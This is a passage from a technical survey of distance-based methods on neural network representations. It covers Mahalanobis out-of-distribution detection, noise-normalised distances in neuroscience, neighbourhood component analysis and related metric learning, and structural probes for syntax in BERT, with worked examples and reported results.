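Detection was weaker without additional steps. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the plain distance caught 54.5% of unfamiliar images, which were photographs of house numbers, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. An earlier method based on the network's output probabilities caught 86.6%. The Mahalanobis method reached 96.4% only after Lee and colleagues combined the distances from several layers and slightly altered each input to bring it closer to its nearest class.

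Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested which directions in a network's representations are useful for classification. They took the 512-dimensional representations of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked the principal directions by variance. A simple classifier using all 512 directions was right on 94.1% of images, as was one using only the nine with the highest variance. A classifier using the other 503 was right on 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

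Detection, measured by AUROC, showed the opposite pattern. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

| Distance to nearest class mean or overall mean | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all directions | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, first 9 directions | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, other 503 directions | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis with total covariance, all directions | 93.92% |
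| Euclidean | 89.33% |

The directions that barely help classify images thus account for all of the method's success at detecting unfamiliar images. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the method works for a different reason than its inventors gave.

Their result suggests that the same distance may be a poor surrogate. After whitening with the total covariance, every direction contributes equally to the average squared distance between two examples, so the nine directions that suffice for classification contribute only 9/512 of it, or less than 2%. Shrinkage should help because it reduces the weight of directions with far below average variance, but it would do harm if the network relied on one of them.

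Recent work has improved the detector mainly by changing the representations before measuring distances. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ rescales each representation to length 1. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a second term to the score, the variance of an input's distances to the class means. A familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an unfamiliar input is more often far from all of them.

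Kim and Yoon tested the methods on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original Mahalanobis method had an average AUROC of 80.2%, slightly below the 80.8% from the network's highest output probability alone. Mahalanobis++ reached 87.8% and MahaVar 88.6%. With rescaled representations, plain Euclidean distance to the class means reached 87.4%, so using the covariance added only about 0.4 points, much less than the rescaling did.

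Kim and Yoon explain MahaVar through neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, when the representations of each class gather tightly around their mean and the class means become equally spaced. Equal spacing of 1,000 means requires at least 999 dimensions, and one of the three networks has only 768. As expected from this explanation, the variance term improved AUROC by 0.3 points for that network, compared with 1.2 for each of the others.

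Uncertainty in a model's output can be a better guide to when the model will be wrong than distance in its representation. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele et al., 2026) compares Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances with several measures of output uncertainty, using models that identify molecules from mass spectra. Overall, the best guide to when to reject an answer was the total uncertainty about which candidate molecule was correct.

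### Distances between brain responses

Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to compare brain activity. In representational similarity analysis, they record responses to several stimuli or movements and compute the distance between every pair of responses. Brain scanners measure activity in small volumes called voxels, whose measurement errors differ in size and are often correlated. Researchers therefore whiten the responses with the covariance of the errors, a step called multivariate noise normalisation. As *Representational models* explains, the Euclidean distance between the whitened responses is the Mahalanobis distance defined by that error covariance. The error covariance resembles a within-class covariance, since both measure how much responses vary when the stimulus or class stays the same.

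*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared the reliability of Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance, correlation and classifier accuracy. The work encouraged the use of noise normalisation, but later tests on other brain-imaging data gave only equivocal support for this practice.

Noise also makes measured distances too large. Suppose two stimuli produce identical responses in 100 voxels, and each measurement has independent errors with variance 1. The true distance is zero, but the expected squared distance between the measured patterns is 200, because squaring prevents the errors from cancelling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that if some responses are noisier than others, this bias can create apparent structure that isn't in the brain.

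The remedy is to measure the difference between the two responses twice, in separate sets of data A and B, and compute

d² = (x − y)ᴬᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)ᴮ,

where Σ is the covariance of the errors. The errors in A and B are independent, so their products average to zero. The result can be negative, which an ordinary squared distance cannot. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* uses this measure to compare the brain's responses to different fingers. A classifier could tell the fingers apart almost perfectly, so its accuracy had little room to show changes, whereas a distance can still grow or shrink. Most trained networks give the same representation every time they receive the same input, so they don't have this measurement noise.

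Choosing λ causes practical trouble here too. *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery* set the shrinkage to 0.4 by hand because the automatic method occasionally produced a covariance matrix that was nearly impossible to invert.

### Do network units compute these distances themselves?

So far, the Mahalanobis distance has been a tool that researchers apply to a network from outside. Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, proposes that the network's own units may compute such distances. Along a single principal direction v with variance s, the Mahalanobis distance from a mean μ is

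|vᵀ(x − μ)|/√s = |wᵀx + b|, with w = v/√s and b = −vᵀμ/√s.

A unit computes the right-hand side if it adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and takes the absolute value of the result. A large output is usually taken to mean that a feature is strongly present, but Oursland interprets a small output as meaning that the input is close to a learned prototype, μ.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't constrain the network, because any nonzero weights w and any constant b fit the formula for some choice of v, s and μ. The proposal becomes testable only if μ and s must match the mean and variance of an actual cluster of inputs. Oursland also points out that whitened data stay white when rotated, so units could together measure the right distances even if none of them matches a principal direction.

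In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2024) tested the idea on small networks trained to read MNIST digits. Some used the absolute value as their activation function, and others used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After training, multiplying the values entering the activation function by anything from 0.1 to 2 left accuracy almost unchanged, as did capping them at half their maximum. But when Oursland shifted these values, the ReLU networks kept their accuracy only for shifts between −3% and +2% of a unit's range, and the absolute-value networks only for shifts within about 1% either way. Oursland takes this as evidence that networks depend on small distances from a boundary and not on the size of large activations.

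The multiplication test is weak evidence, because both activation functions turn a doubled input into a doubled output. Multiplying every hidden unit by the same positive factor therefore multiplies each class's score by that factor, apart from a constant, so the highest-scoring class usually stays the same whatever the activations mean. Oursland acknowledges that a normalisation step may hide the effects of scaling, and that the experiments can't rule out the usual reading because it has no agreed definition. Oursland also measured accuracy on the training images.

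A second set of experiments, in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025), gave mixed results. Each network's final layer had to give the correct class either a large value, as a measure of strength would, or a small one, as a distance would. The table shows average accuracy on MNIST test images over 20 runs.

| Activation function | Ordinary network | Correct class must be large | Correct class must be small |
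|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.62% | 56.31% | 96.46% |
| Absolute value | 95.87% | 95.95% | 92.25% |

The ReLU results fit the hypothesis, but the absolute-value results go against it, even though the algebra is exact only for the absolute value. Oursland also describes a more ordinary explanation for the ReLU failure. Each class is the wrong answer for about 90% of the images, so training pushes its output towards zero most of the time, and a ReLU unit that always outputs zero stops learning. A third of the output units in these networks never became active.

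Oursland then designed a final layer that explicitly computes a weighted distance from one learned point per class. Networks with this layer reached 97.3% to 97.6%. They trained for 50,000 passes through the data, while the accuracies listed for the ordinary networks are the same as those reported after 5,000 passes, so longer training may explain some of the gain. The result shows that a network can work well when its designer builds distances into it, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks compute them.

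*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025), the most recent work in the series, considers training objectives of the form L = log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ), where each dⱼ is the distance to a prototype. The derivative of L with respect to dᵢ is −rᵢ, where rᵢ = exp(−dᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ). These rᵢ have the same form as the weights in soft-kNN, so each prototype learns from an input in proportion to its weight. As Oursland notes, the result holds for any numbers dⱼ, whether or not they are distances, so it can't show what a network's units measure.

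## Learning the metric with neighbourhood component analysis

Neighbourhood component analysis (NCA) fits the metric to predict labels, instead of computing it from a covariance matrix. Given labelled examples, it searches for the linear map A under which each example's neighbours best predict its label. The metric matrix is then M = AᵀA. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues introduced the method in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis* (2004). NCA can fit the whole of M, whereas Lowe's earlier method fitted one weight per feature.

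### Why counting errors gives no direction

The obvious goal is leave-one-out accuracy, the number of examples the nearest-neighbour rule labels correctly when no example can vote on its own label. In the four-point example, suppose the second coordinate has weight 1 and the first has weight w. Each point is then at squared distance 16 from the other member of its class and w + 1 from the closest member of the other class. The rule therefore gets all four points wrong when w is below 15 and all four right when w is above 15.

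Gradient methods improve a parameter by following the slope of the objective, and here the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Raising w from 3 to 14 is progress, but the count doesn't change. More examples add more jumps, but the count is still flat between them.

### A soft count of correct answers

Goldberger and colleagues replace the nearest neighbour with a random one. Each example xᵢ picks another example xⱼ with probability

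pᵢⱼ = exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axⱼ‖²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axₖ‖²), with pᵢᵢ = 0,

and copies its label. These are the soft-kNN weights at T = 1. The probability that xᵢ gets the right label is pᵢ, the sum of pᵢⱼ over all other examples in its class. NCA maximises

f(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ,

which is the expected number of correctly labelled examples. A small change in A now produces a small change in f.

Under Euclidean distance, the point (0, 0) is at squared distance 16 from the other point in its class, 2 from (1, 1) and 26 from (1, 5). It picks the point in its class with probability e⁻¹⁶/(e⁻¹⁶ + e⁻² + e⁻²⁶), or about 0.0000008. The probability is about the same for each of the other three points, so f is about 0.000003 out of a possible 4.

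Now let M be the diagonal matrix diag(4, 0.1). The classmate is at a squared distance of 1.6, and the other two points are at 4.1 and 6.5. The probability rises to 0.92, and f rises to 3.62.

### What the gradient pulls and pushes

Write xᵢⱼ for the difference xᵢ − xⱼ. The squared distance ‖Axᵢⱼ‖² has the gradient 2Axᵢⱼxᵢⱼᵀ with respect to A. Increasing the distance to xⱼ lowers pᵢⱼ, and increasing the distance to any other example raises it. Combining these effects gives

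∂f/∂A = 2A Σᵢ ( pᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ xᵢₖxᵢₖᵀ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼxᵢⱼᵀ ),

where k runs over all other examples and j only over those in the same class as xᵢ. The first term pushes every example away from xᵢ, and the second pulls its classmates closer. Because classmates appear in both terms, the net effect is easier to see one pair at a time:

- A classmate xⱼ has the coefficient −(1 − pᵢ)pᵢⱼ, so A changes to bring it closer.
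- An example xₖ from another class has the coefficient pᵢpᵢₖ, so A changes to move it away.

In both cases, an example has little effect if it is unlikely to be chosen as xᵢ's neighbour. This lets NCA handle a class with several separate clusters, since each example needs only some other members of its class nearby.

For each xᵢ, the pulls and the pushes each add up to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This total is largest when pᵢ is one half and close to zero when pᵢ is near 0 or 1. Examples that the metric almost always classifies correctly, or almost always gets wrong, therefore have little influence on A.

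Goldberger and colleagues also tried maximising g(A) = Σᵢ log pᵢ, the log-probability of classifying every example correctly. This divides each example's contribution to the gradient by pᵢ, so its pulls and pushes each add up to 1 − pᵢ. The worst-classified examples therefore have the most influence, which helps if the starting metric is poor but does harm if their labels are wrong. In their experiments, the two objectives gave very similar results.

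### Scale and rank

The formula for pᵢⱼ has no temperature T because the scale of A serves the same purpose. Multiplying A by c has the same effect as dividing T by c². NCA therefore learns how many neighbours to use as well as how to weight the directions.

The perplexity, which is the exponential of the entropy of the pᵢⱼ, measures the effective number of neighbours. It equals 5 if the probability is divided equally among five neighbours. Under diag(4, 0.1), the point (0, 0) has a perplexity of about 1.4, and doubling A reduces it to almost 1. Using the fitted A with a different voting rule, such as an equal vote among ten neighbours, discards the effective number of neighbours that NCA learned.

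The matrix A can have fewer rows than columns, and the same gradient still applies. For a layer of 640 neurons, an A with two rows projects the representations into two dimensions and has 1,280 entries, far fewer than a full M. The vote then uses only the projected points, which take less storage and are faster to search.

Goldberger and colleagues illustrated this with five classes arranged in concentric circles, plus a third coordinate of pure noise. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of highest variance, kept the noise when its variance was large enough. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates class means relative to the spread within classes, failed because these classes are not linearly separable. NCA found the plane containing the circles.

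### Flat starting regions

The value 0.000003 shows a practical problem with the objective. All four pᵢ are so close to zero that the gradient almost vanishes. If A starts as the identity matrix, the largest entry of the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.0001. With a step size of 0.1, that entry of A would change by 0.00001, and an optimiser might stop there as if it had converged.

Rescaling the data or the starting map avoids this.

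| Starting metric | Squared distance from (0, 0) to its classmate | Squared distance to (1, 1) | f, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 16 | 2 | 0.000003 |
| Euclidean, A multiplied by 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| Each coordinate divided by its standard deviation | 3.76 | 4.24 | 2.39 |
| diag(4, 0.1) | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.62 |

Multiplying A by 0.1 keeps the neighbours in the same order but raises the magnitude of the largest gradient entry to about 1.3. The log objective also avoids the flat region, since its gradient at the Euclidean start has an entry with a magnitude of about 120.

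Standardising each coordinate is often not enough for a wide layer. With 640 standardised neurons, the average squared distance between two examples is 1,280, and exp(−1280) rounds to zero in double precision. If this happens for all of an example's neighbours, the formula becomes 0/0. *Fast low-rank metric learning* (Oneaţă, 2011) recommends subtracting the smallest squared distance from all of them before taking exponentials. This prevents the division by zero without changing the probabilities. Because the probabilities are unchanged, the flat region remains, so the starting A must also be small enough for several neighbours to have a realistic chance of being picked.

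### Local optima and cost

The objective is not convex, so the result depends on where A starts. Oneaţă compared starting points on a set of 178 wines from three classes, measuring leave-one-out accuracy in two dimensions. Training raised accuracy from 48.9% to 97.8% with a random start, from 94.9% to 100% with PCA, and from 98.9% to 100% with LDA. Across several datasets, Oneaţă found that whitening with the within-class covariance was usually the best start, though a random start occasionally gave a better final score. It is therefore worth running NCA from several starting points and comparing the fitted metrics as well as their scores.

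Every evaluation of f compares each example with all the others, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, each step involves about 100 million ordered pairs. Oneaţă cites one study of satellite-type images that could use only 10% of its data for this reason.

Training on a random subset takes less computation, but neighbours are farther apart in a sparse sample, so the fitted A tends to be too small in scale for the full dataset. When Oneaţă fitted A to a third of the wines, it separated that third perfectly but misclassified some examples once all the wines were included. A better approach is to pick a few examples at each step and compute their probabilities against the whole dataset. In Oneaţă's tests, this gave results similar to full NCA.

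### Overfitting

Goldberger and colleagues wrote that they had never seen NCA overfit and that higher training values of f went with better test performance. Oneaţă disagrees, pointing out that A tends to keep growing and that overfitting is especially serious when there are far fewer examples than dimensions.

Suppose a layer has 640 neurons and there are 500 stored examples with linearly independent representations. A map with a single row has 640 entries, and requiring it to send each example to a chosen number gives only 500 equations, so a solution always exists. The map can send one class to 0 and the other to 100, which makes f practically perfect even if the labels were assigned at random. Leaving each example out of its own vote doesn't prevent this, because its label was already used to fit A. Restricting the rank doesn't prevent it either, since one row is enough.

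The matrix A can also grow without limit when there are many examples. In the four-point example, if the metric ignores the second coordinate, f is 3.86 when the first coordinate has weight 4 and 3.999 when it has weight 9. As the weight increases, f approaches 4 but never reaches it. At large weights, each vote depends on a single neighbour, which makes predictions on new inputs sensitive to noise.

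The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise f(A) − λΣAᵢⱼ², where the sum runs over all entries of A. This λ is separate from the shrinkage weight. If λ is 0.1 and the metric ignores the second coordinate, the best weight for the first is about 4.3. *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022) derives such a penalty from a Gaussian prior on the entries of A and credits this version of NCA to Yang and Laaksonen. One can choose λ and the rank by testing several values on held-out data.

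Another option is early stopping. Oneaţă measured the error on a held-out part of the MNIST training data after every step and kept the A from the step with the lowest error, which was the 98th in one run. Scikit-learn's widely used *NeighborhoodComponentsAnalysis* has settings for the rank, the starting map and the number of steps (50 by default), but not for a penalty.

### Related methods

*Distance Metric Learning for Kernel Machines* (2012) describes NCA as one of several methods that replace the leave-one-out error with a loss that is easier to minimise. Another is large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), which compares distances directly and uses no probabilities. Huang and Sun (2017), in *Kernel Regression with Sparse Metric Learning*, summarise its aim as giving each example neighbours of its own class, with other classes a large margin farther away. For an example xᵢ, a chosen neighbour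 xⱼ from its class and an example xₖ from another class, the loss is

max(0, 1 + d²(xᵢ, xⱼ) − d²(xᵢ, xₖ)).

Under Euclidean distance, the loss for (0, 0), its classmate and (1, 1) is 1 + 16 − 2 = 15, and it falls steadily as M improves, so LMNN has no flat region at the start. Under diag(4, 0.1), the loss is zero, so this triplet stops influencing M. The objective is convex in M, so every local optimum is a global one, but the classmates that should be neighbours must be chosen in advance.

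Maximally collapsing metric learning (MCML) uses NCA's probabilities with a different objective. The University of Toronto's *Dimensionality Reduction @ Toronto* describes it as a convex reformulation of NCA. MCML averages log pᵢⱼ over all classmates, whereas the log version of NCA sums pᵢⱼ over them and then takes the logarithm. MCML therefore pulls each example towards its entire class, which works poorly when a class consists of separate clusters. In the four-point example, each point has only one classmate, so the two objectives are identical.

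For continuous targets, *Metric Learning for Kernel Regression* (2007) introduced a method known as MLKR. It predicts each value from the others by ŷᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼyⱼ and minimises Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)². The gradient is

4A Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (ŷᵢ − yⱼ) xᵢⱼxᵢⱼᵀ.

If the prediction for xᵢ is too high, a step against the gradient moves neighbours with values above ŷᵢ farther away and those with values below it closer. Huang and Sun add a penalty equal to the sum of the lengths of M's rows. The penalty tends to set whole rows to zero, so the metric ignores the corresponding inputs. On a hidden layer, it would select a subset of neurons.

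Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*, used MLKR to predict the binding energies of small clusters of molecules, such as sulphuric acid and water. Their k-NN models were nearly as accurate as a standard kernel method with a small fraction of the computation, and they worked on datasets of more than 250,000 entries. Users can also inspect the clusters each prediction is based on.

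Goldberger and colleagues suggested replacing the linear map with a neural network. They trained a small network on pairs of photographs showing different people's faces at nearly the same rotation and size, so that it would place the two faces in each pair close together in two dimensions. The network arranged the faces in polar coordinates of rotation and size, although the training did not specify how to represent either.

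Training a deep network with the NCA objective is harder because each step changes the representations of all the examples, and recomputing them every time would be too slow. *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis* (2018) avoids this by storing a vector of 128 numbers for each training image. The method blends an image's new vector into the stored one only when that image comes up in training, so most stored vectors are slightly out of date. For a million images, the vectors take up 0.5 gigabytes, and NCA adds about 30% to the training time.

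The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for a 50-layer network trained in the ordinary way and one trained with NCA.

| Training | Network's own final layer | Nearest neighbour | 30 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.01% | 71.35% | 75.09% |
| NCA | none | 74.34% | 76.67% |

The temperature still mattered because every vector had length 1, so the map could no longer set the scale. Accuracy was best at 0.05, and training did not converge at 0.02.

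NCA also preserved more detail within classes. In one test, both kinds of network learned only 20 broad categories of photographs, and k-NN then classified images into 100 finer ones. It was right on 62.3% of images with the NCA network and 54.2% with the ordinary one. This is consistent with NCA's objective, which requires each example to be near only some of the others in its class.

The NCA networks and the ordinary ones disagreed on 15% of ImageNet validation images, even though their accuracies were within about 1.2 percentage points of each other. *Improving Generalization* takes this as evidence of a significantly different representation. Some of the disagreement may come from random starts, since two ordinary networks trained from different ones also disagree on some images. Training with NCA also produces a new network, so studying an existing one requires keeping its layers fixed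 and fitting only A.

### Using the network's outputs as the target

Standard NCA learns which examples share a true label. To build a surrogate, one can replace the true labels with the network's predicted classes. The objective f is then the expected number of examples on which the vote agrees with the network.

The same representations can require opposite metrics for different networks. Suppose a second network uses only the second coordinate and assigns a point to class A if that coordinate is below 2.5. It puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) in class A, and (0, 4) and (1, 5) in class B. The table gives f for each network's predictions.

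| Metric | Network using the first coordinate | Network using the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.000003 | 3.999 |
| diag(4, 0.1) | 3.62 | 0.30 |

Predicted classes leave out the network's confidence. Goldberger and colleagues describe an extension called soft matches, which weights each pair of examples by how well their targets agree. If qᵢ is the network's list of class probabilities for xᵢ, a natural version maximises Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(qᵢ · qⱼ), where qᵢ · qⱼ is the probability that labels drawn from the two lists match.

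However, this version favours confident neighbours over similar ones. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two classes for an input. A neighbour with the same probabilities scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a neighbour with probabilities of 1 and 0 scores 0.6. Maximising the score would make the surrogate more confident than the network.

Comparing the whole vote with the network's output avoids this problem. The vote for xᵢ is Σⱼ pᵢⱼqⱼ, and one can choose A to maximise

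Σᵢ Σ_c q_ic log(Σⱼ pᵢⱼq_jc),

where c runs over the classes. For each input, this is highest when the vote equals the network's probabilities. If every qᵢ assigns probability 1 to a single class, it reduces to the log version of NCA. For a network that outputs numbers, MLKR does the same job with squared error. It also works on a classifier's scores before the softmax, where the difference between two very confident predictions is easier to see.

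Network outputs are also easier to collect than human labels, because the network can label any number of new inputs. This makes it practical to use many more examples than the layer has neurons, which reduces the risk of overfitting. It is better to use inputs that the network did not see in training, since networks are often more confident on their training examples. Agreement must be measured on examples that were not used to fit A or to choose the penalty and rank.

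*Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is a useful parallel from medicine because it fitted NCA to decisions that may have been wrong. It was posted in 2026 but cites nothing later than 2007, so the work probably dates from around then. The data recorded whether doctors had sent each of 2,287 pneumonia patients to hospital or treated them at home. The method flagged a decision as unusual if the decisions for similar patients made it improbable. A panel of three physicians judged 100 of the cases and found 23 unusual.

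Valko and colleagues scored each metric by the average share of unusual decisions it detected at false alarm rates up to 5%. Guessing would score 2.5%. With a soft vote among the 40 nearest patients, NCA scored 20.2%, Mahalanobis distance 15.0% and Euclidean distance 8.0%. When they used the metric only to select the 40 patients and then fitted a separate model to them, NCA scored 16.8%, Mahalanobis distance 17.6% and Euclidean distance 16.4%. The choice of metric mattered much more when it also set the weight of each patient's vote, though 23 unusual cases are too few for a precise comparison.

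### NCA against simpler metrics

Goldberger and colleagues tested NCA on six datasets, and on each it was at least as accurate as Euclidean distance and two kinds of whitening. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, November 2026) reports a larger comparison that is less favourable to NCA. It covers eight metrics on 13 datasets, ranging from measurements of flowers to small images of clothing. Touza used the same k-NN rule with every metric and chose k on the training data. The table shows five of the metrics, including ITML, which fits M to labels while keeping it close to a starting matrix. The last column shows how much accuracy fell when Touza added noise to each feature of the test inputs, with a standard deviation half that of the feature.

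| Metric | Mean accuracy | Mean rank among eight (lower is better) | Points lost with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 87.37% | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Mahalanobis, regularised | 84.65% | 5.69 | 14.34 |
| NCA | 85.88% | 5.00 | 6.49 |
| LMNN | 87.72% | 3.54 | 4.10 |
| ITML | 86.80% | 3.46 | 8.36 |

The overall differences between the eight metrics were not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Much of the gap between NCA and Euclidean distance comes from one dataset, Ecoli, in which some classes have only a few examples. NCA averaged 74.0% there, compared with 86.3% for Euclidean distance. Without Ecoli, the difference in their mean accuracies shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.6. LMNN's software could not handle such small classes, so its Ecoli result is the Euclidean one.

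According to Touza, the sensitivity to noise arises because metrics fitted with NCA's objective are sharp. The median chosen k was 1 with NCA and between 4 and 6 with the other four metrics in the table. Touza ran NCA for 100 steps in scikit-learn. A penalty on A might have reduced the problem.

The differences were much larger on an artificial task with irrelevant features. One feature determined which of two others decided the label, and Touza added up to eight more that had no effect on the label. The table gives accuracy after training on 800 examples.

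| Irrelevant features | Euclidean | NCA | LMNN | One weight per feature, fitted by an evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 89.9% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 64.9% | 86.5% | 66.1% | 91.5% |
| 8 | 58.5% | 75.3% | 58.9% | 90.4% |

NCA handled irrelevant features far better than Euclidean distance or LMNN did. The diagonal metric, which has 11 weights to fit rather than the 66 free entries of a full M, did better still.

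Touza measured accuracy against true labels, using the original features or their principal components, and did not measure agreement with a network. A hidden layer may resemble the artificial task in having many directions that the network barely uses. But Touza's irrelevant features varied as much as the relevant ones, whereas in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier the nine directions that sufficed for classification also had the highest variance, so Euclidean distance already gave them a large influence. The diagonal metric also benefited from each irrelevant feature being a separate coordinate. If the directions that a network ignores are combinations of many neurons, weighting individual neurons cannot remove them, and the metric needs off-diagonal entries.

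## What a fitted metric shows about a representation

Researchers use a fitted metric to make predictions and to describe the layer. If a matrix M makes distances between representations match a known structure, such as the grammar of a sentence, then the layer holds that structure in a form that a linear map can extract.

### Reading the matrix

Like a covariance matrix, M has principal directions, and it multiplies the squared difference along each one by a weight, the eigenvalue mᵢ. For the metric diag(4, 0.1) in the four-point example, the directions are the coordinate axes and the weights are 4 and 0.1. The rows of A are harder to interpret because multiplying A on the left by a rotation matrix changes the rows but not M, so a single row has no fixed meaning.

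The rank of M is the number of directions with a nonzero weight. Fitted weights are rarely exactly zero, so an effective rank is often more useful. One common formula is (Σmᵢ)²/Σmᵢ², which equals k if k directions have equal weights and the rest have none. For diag(4, 0.1) it is 1.05, which suggests that the metric depends almost entirely on the first coordinate.

How much a coordinate contributes to the squared distance depends on its variance as well as its weight. The first coordinate has 40 times the weight of the second, but the second has 17 times the variance of the first. The first coordinate therefore supplies only 70% of the squared distance averaged over all pairs of points. If the representations don't vary at all along some direction, the data can't determine its weight.

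Principal directions also have no names. In a layer of 768 neurons, each one is a list of 768 numbers. To connect M to something meaningful, researchers can fit M so that distances match a human-named structure, or learn which named features predict the layer's plain distances.

### The structural probe

A dependency parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

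Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in BERT and in ELMo, an older language model. Neither model had received parse trees in training. Both produce a vector hᵢ for each word in its context, and the probe is a single linear map B, shared by all sentences. Its squared distance is ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², so M = BᵀB. With the language model's weights fixed, Hewitt and Manning chose B to minimise

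Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | t(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

where t(i, j) is the distance in the tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

Hewitt and Manning matched squared distance to the number of links between words in the parse tree because this worked better than matching distance itself, and they left the reason open. A likely reason is that squared distance can match any tree exactly. If each link has its own perpendicular direction and linked words are one unit apart, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distance can't match even a tree in which one word has three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the central word and 2 away from the other dependents, so every two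 dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the central word, which is impossible for three.

To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning joined the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many true links it contained. They also computed the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

| Representation | True links recovered | Rank correlation |
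|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| The same, after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The distance between two linked words doesn't show which one depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore fitted a second map so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector would match the word's depth in the tree. The map fitted to layer 16 of BERT-large identified the root word in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the one fitted to the untrained recurrent layer.

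They also limited the number of rows in B. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, although the layers have 768 or 1,024 neurons. The probe uses the same small set of directions for every sentence, and that set is not much larger than the 49 dimensions needed to copy the tree of a single 50-word sentence exactly.

A probe can only show whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract, as *Finding Syntax* warns, so these scores don't measure how much grammar a model has learned. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a more conventional parser that has the same small number of parameters. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 percentage points more in English. The structural probe tests the narrower claim that one distance, defined over the whole layer, reflects the whole tree.

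### Nonlinear and polar variants

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the probe's distance with a curved one:

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²/2σ²).

The exponential is the raw weight from soft-kNN with T = 2σ². The matrix B has the same number of entries as before. On multilingual BERT, the share of links recovered rose in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. They also note that the formula resembles attention, the operation BERT uses to mix information between words.

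Their scores don't support the first conclusion. For any given B, the curved distance increases whenever the straight one does, so both put the pairs of words in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on that order. A linear map with ordinary distance could therefore produce every tree the curved probe found, and the curved formula must have helped by leading the fit to a better B. This plausibly happened because, as White and colleagues note, the exponential makes the fit less sensitive to distant pairs. That helps with recovering links but not with ranking all the distances, and in English the rank correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721.

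Distance also can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the two trees have the same shape. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024), the probe uses the direction of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) as well as its length. The training objective adds a term that makes links of the same type, such as verb to subject, point the same way and links of different types perpendicular.

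Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether the angle between two links reveals that they have the same type. The polar probe scored 95% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The unprocessed representations scored 80% and the structural probe only 74%, so fitting B to distances had discarded information about link types that the layer contained. A low weight in M therefore shows only that a direction didn't help to match the target, and the direction may still carry other information. The polar probe recovered links about as well as the structural probe did, and also worked best with about 128 dimensions.

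### From layer to layer

*Derivational Probing* (2025) fits structural probes to successive layers of BERT to find where each part of the tree appears. It summarises the answer as an expected layer, the average layer number weighted by how much the score improves at each layer. For example, if the score is 40% before the first layer, 60% after it and 70% after the second, the expected layer is (20 × 1 + 10 × 2)/30, or about 1.3.

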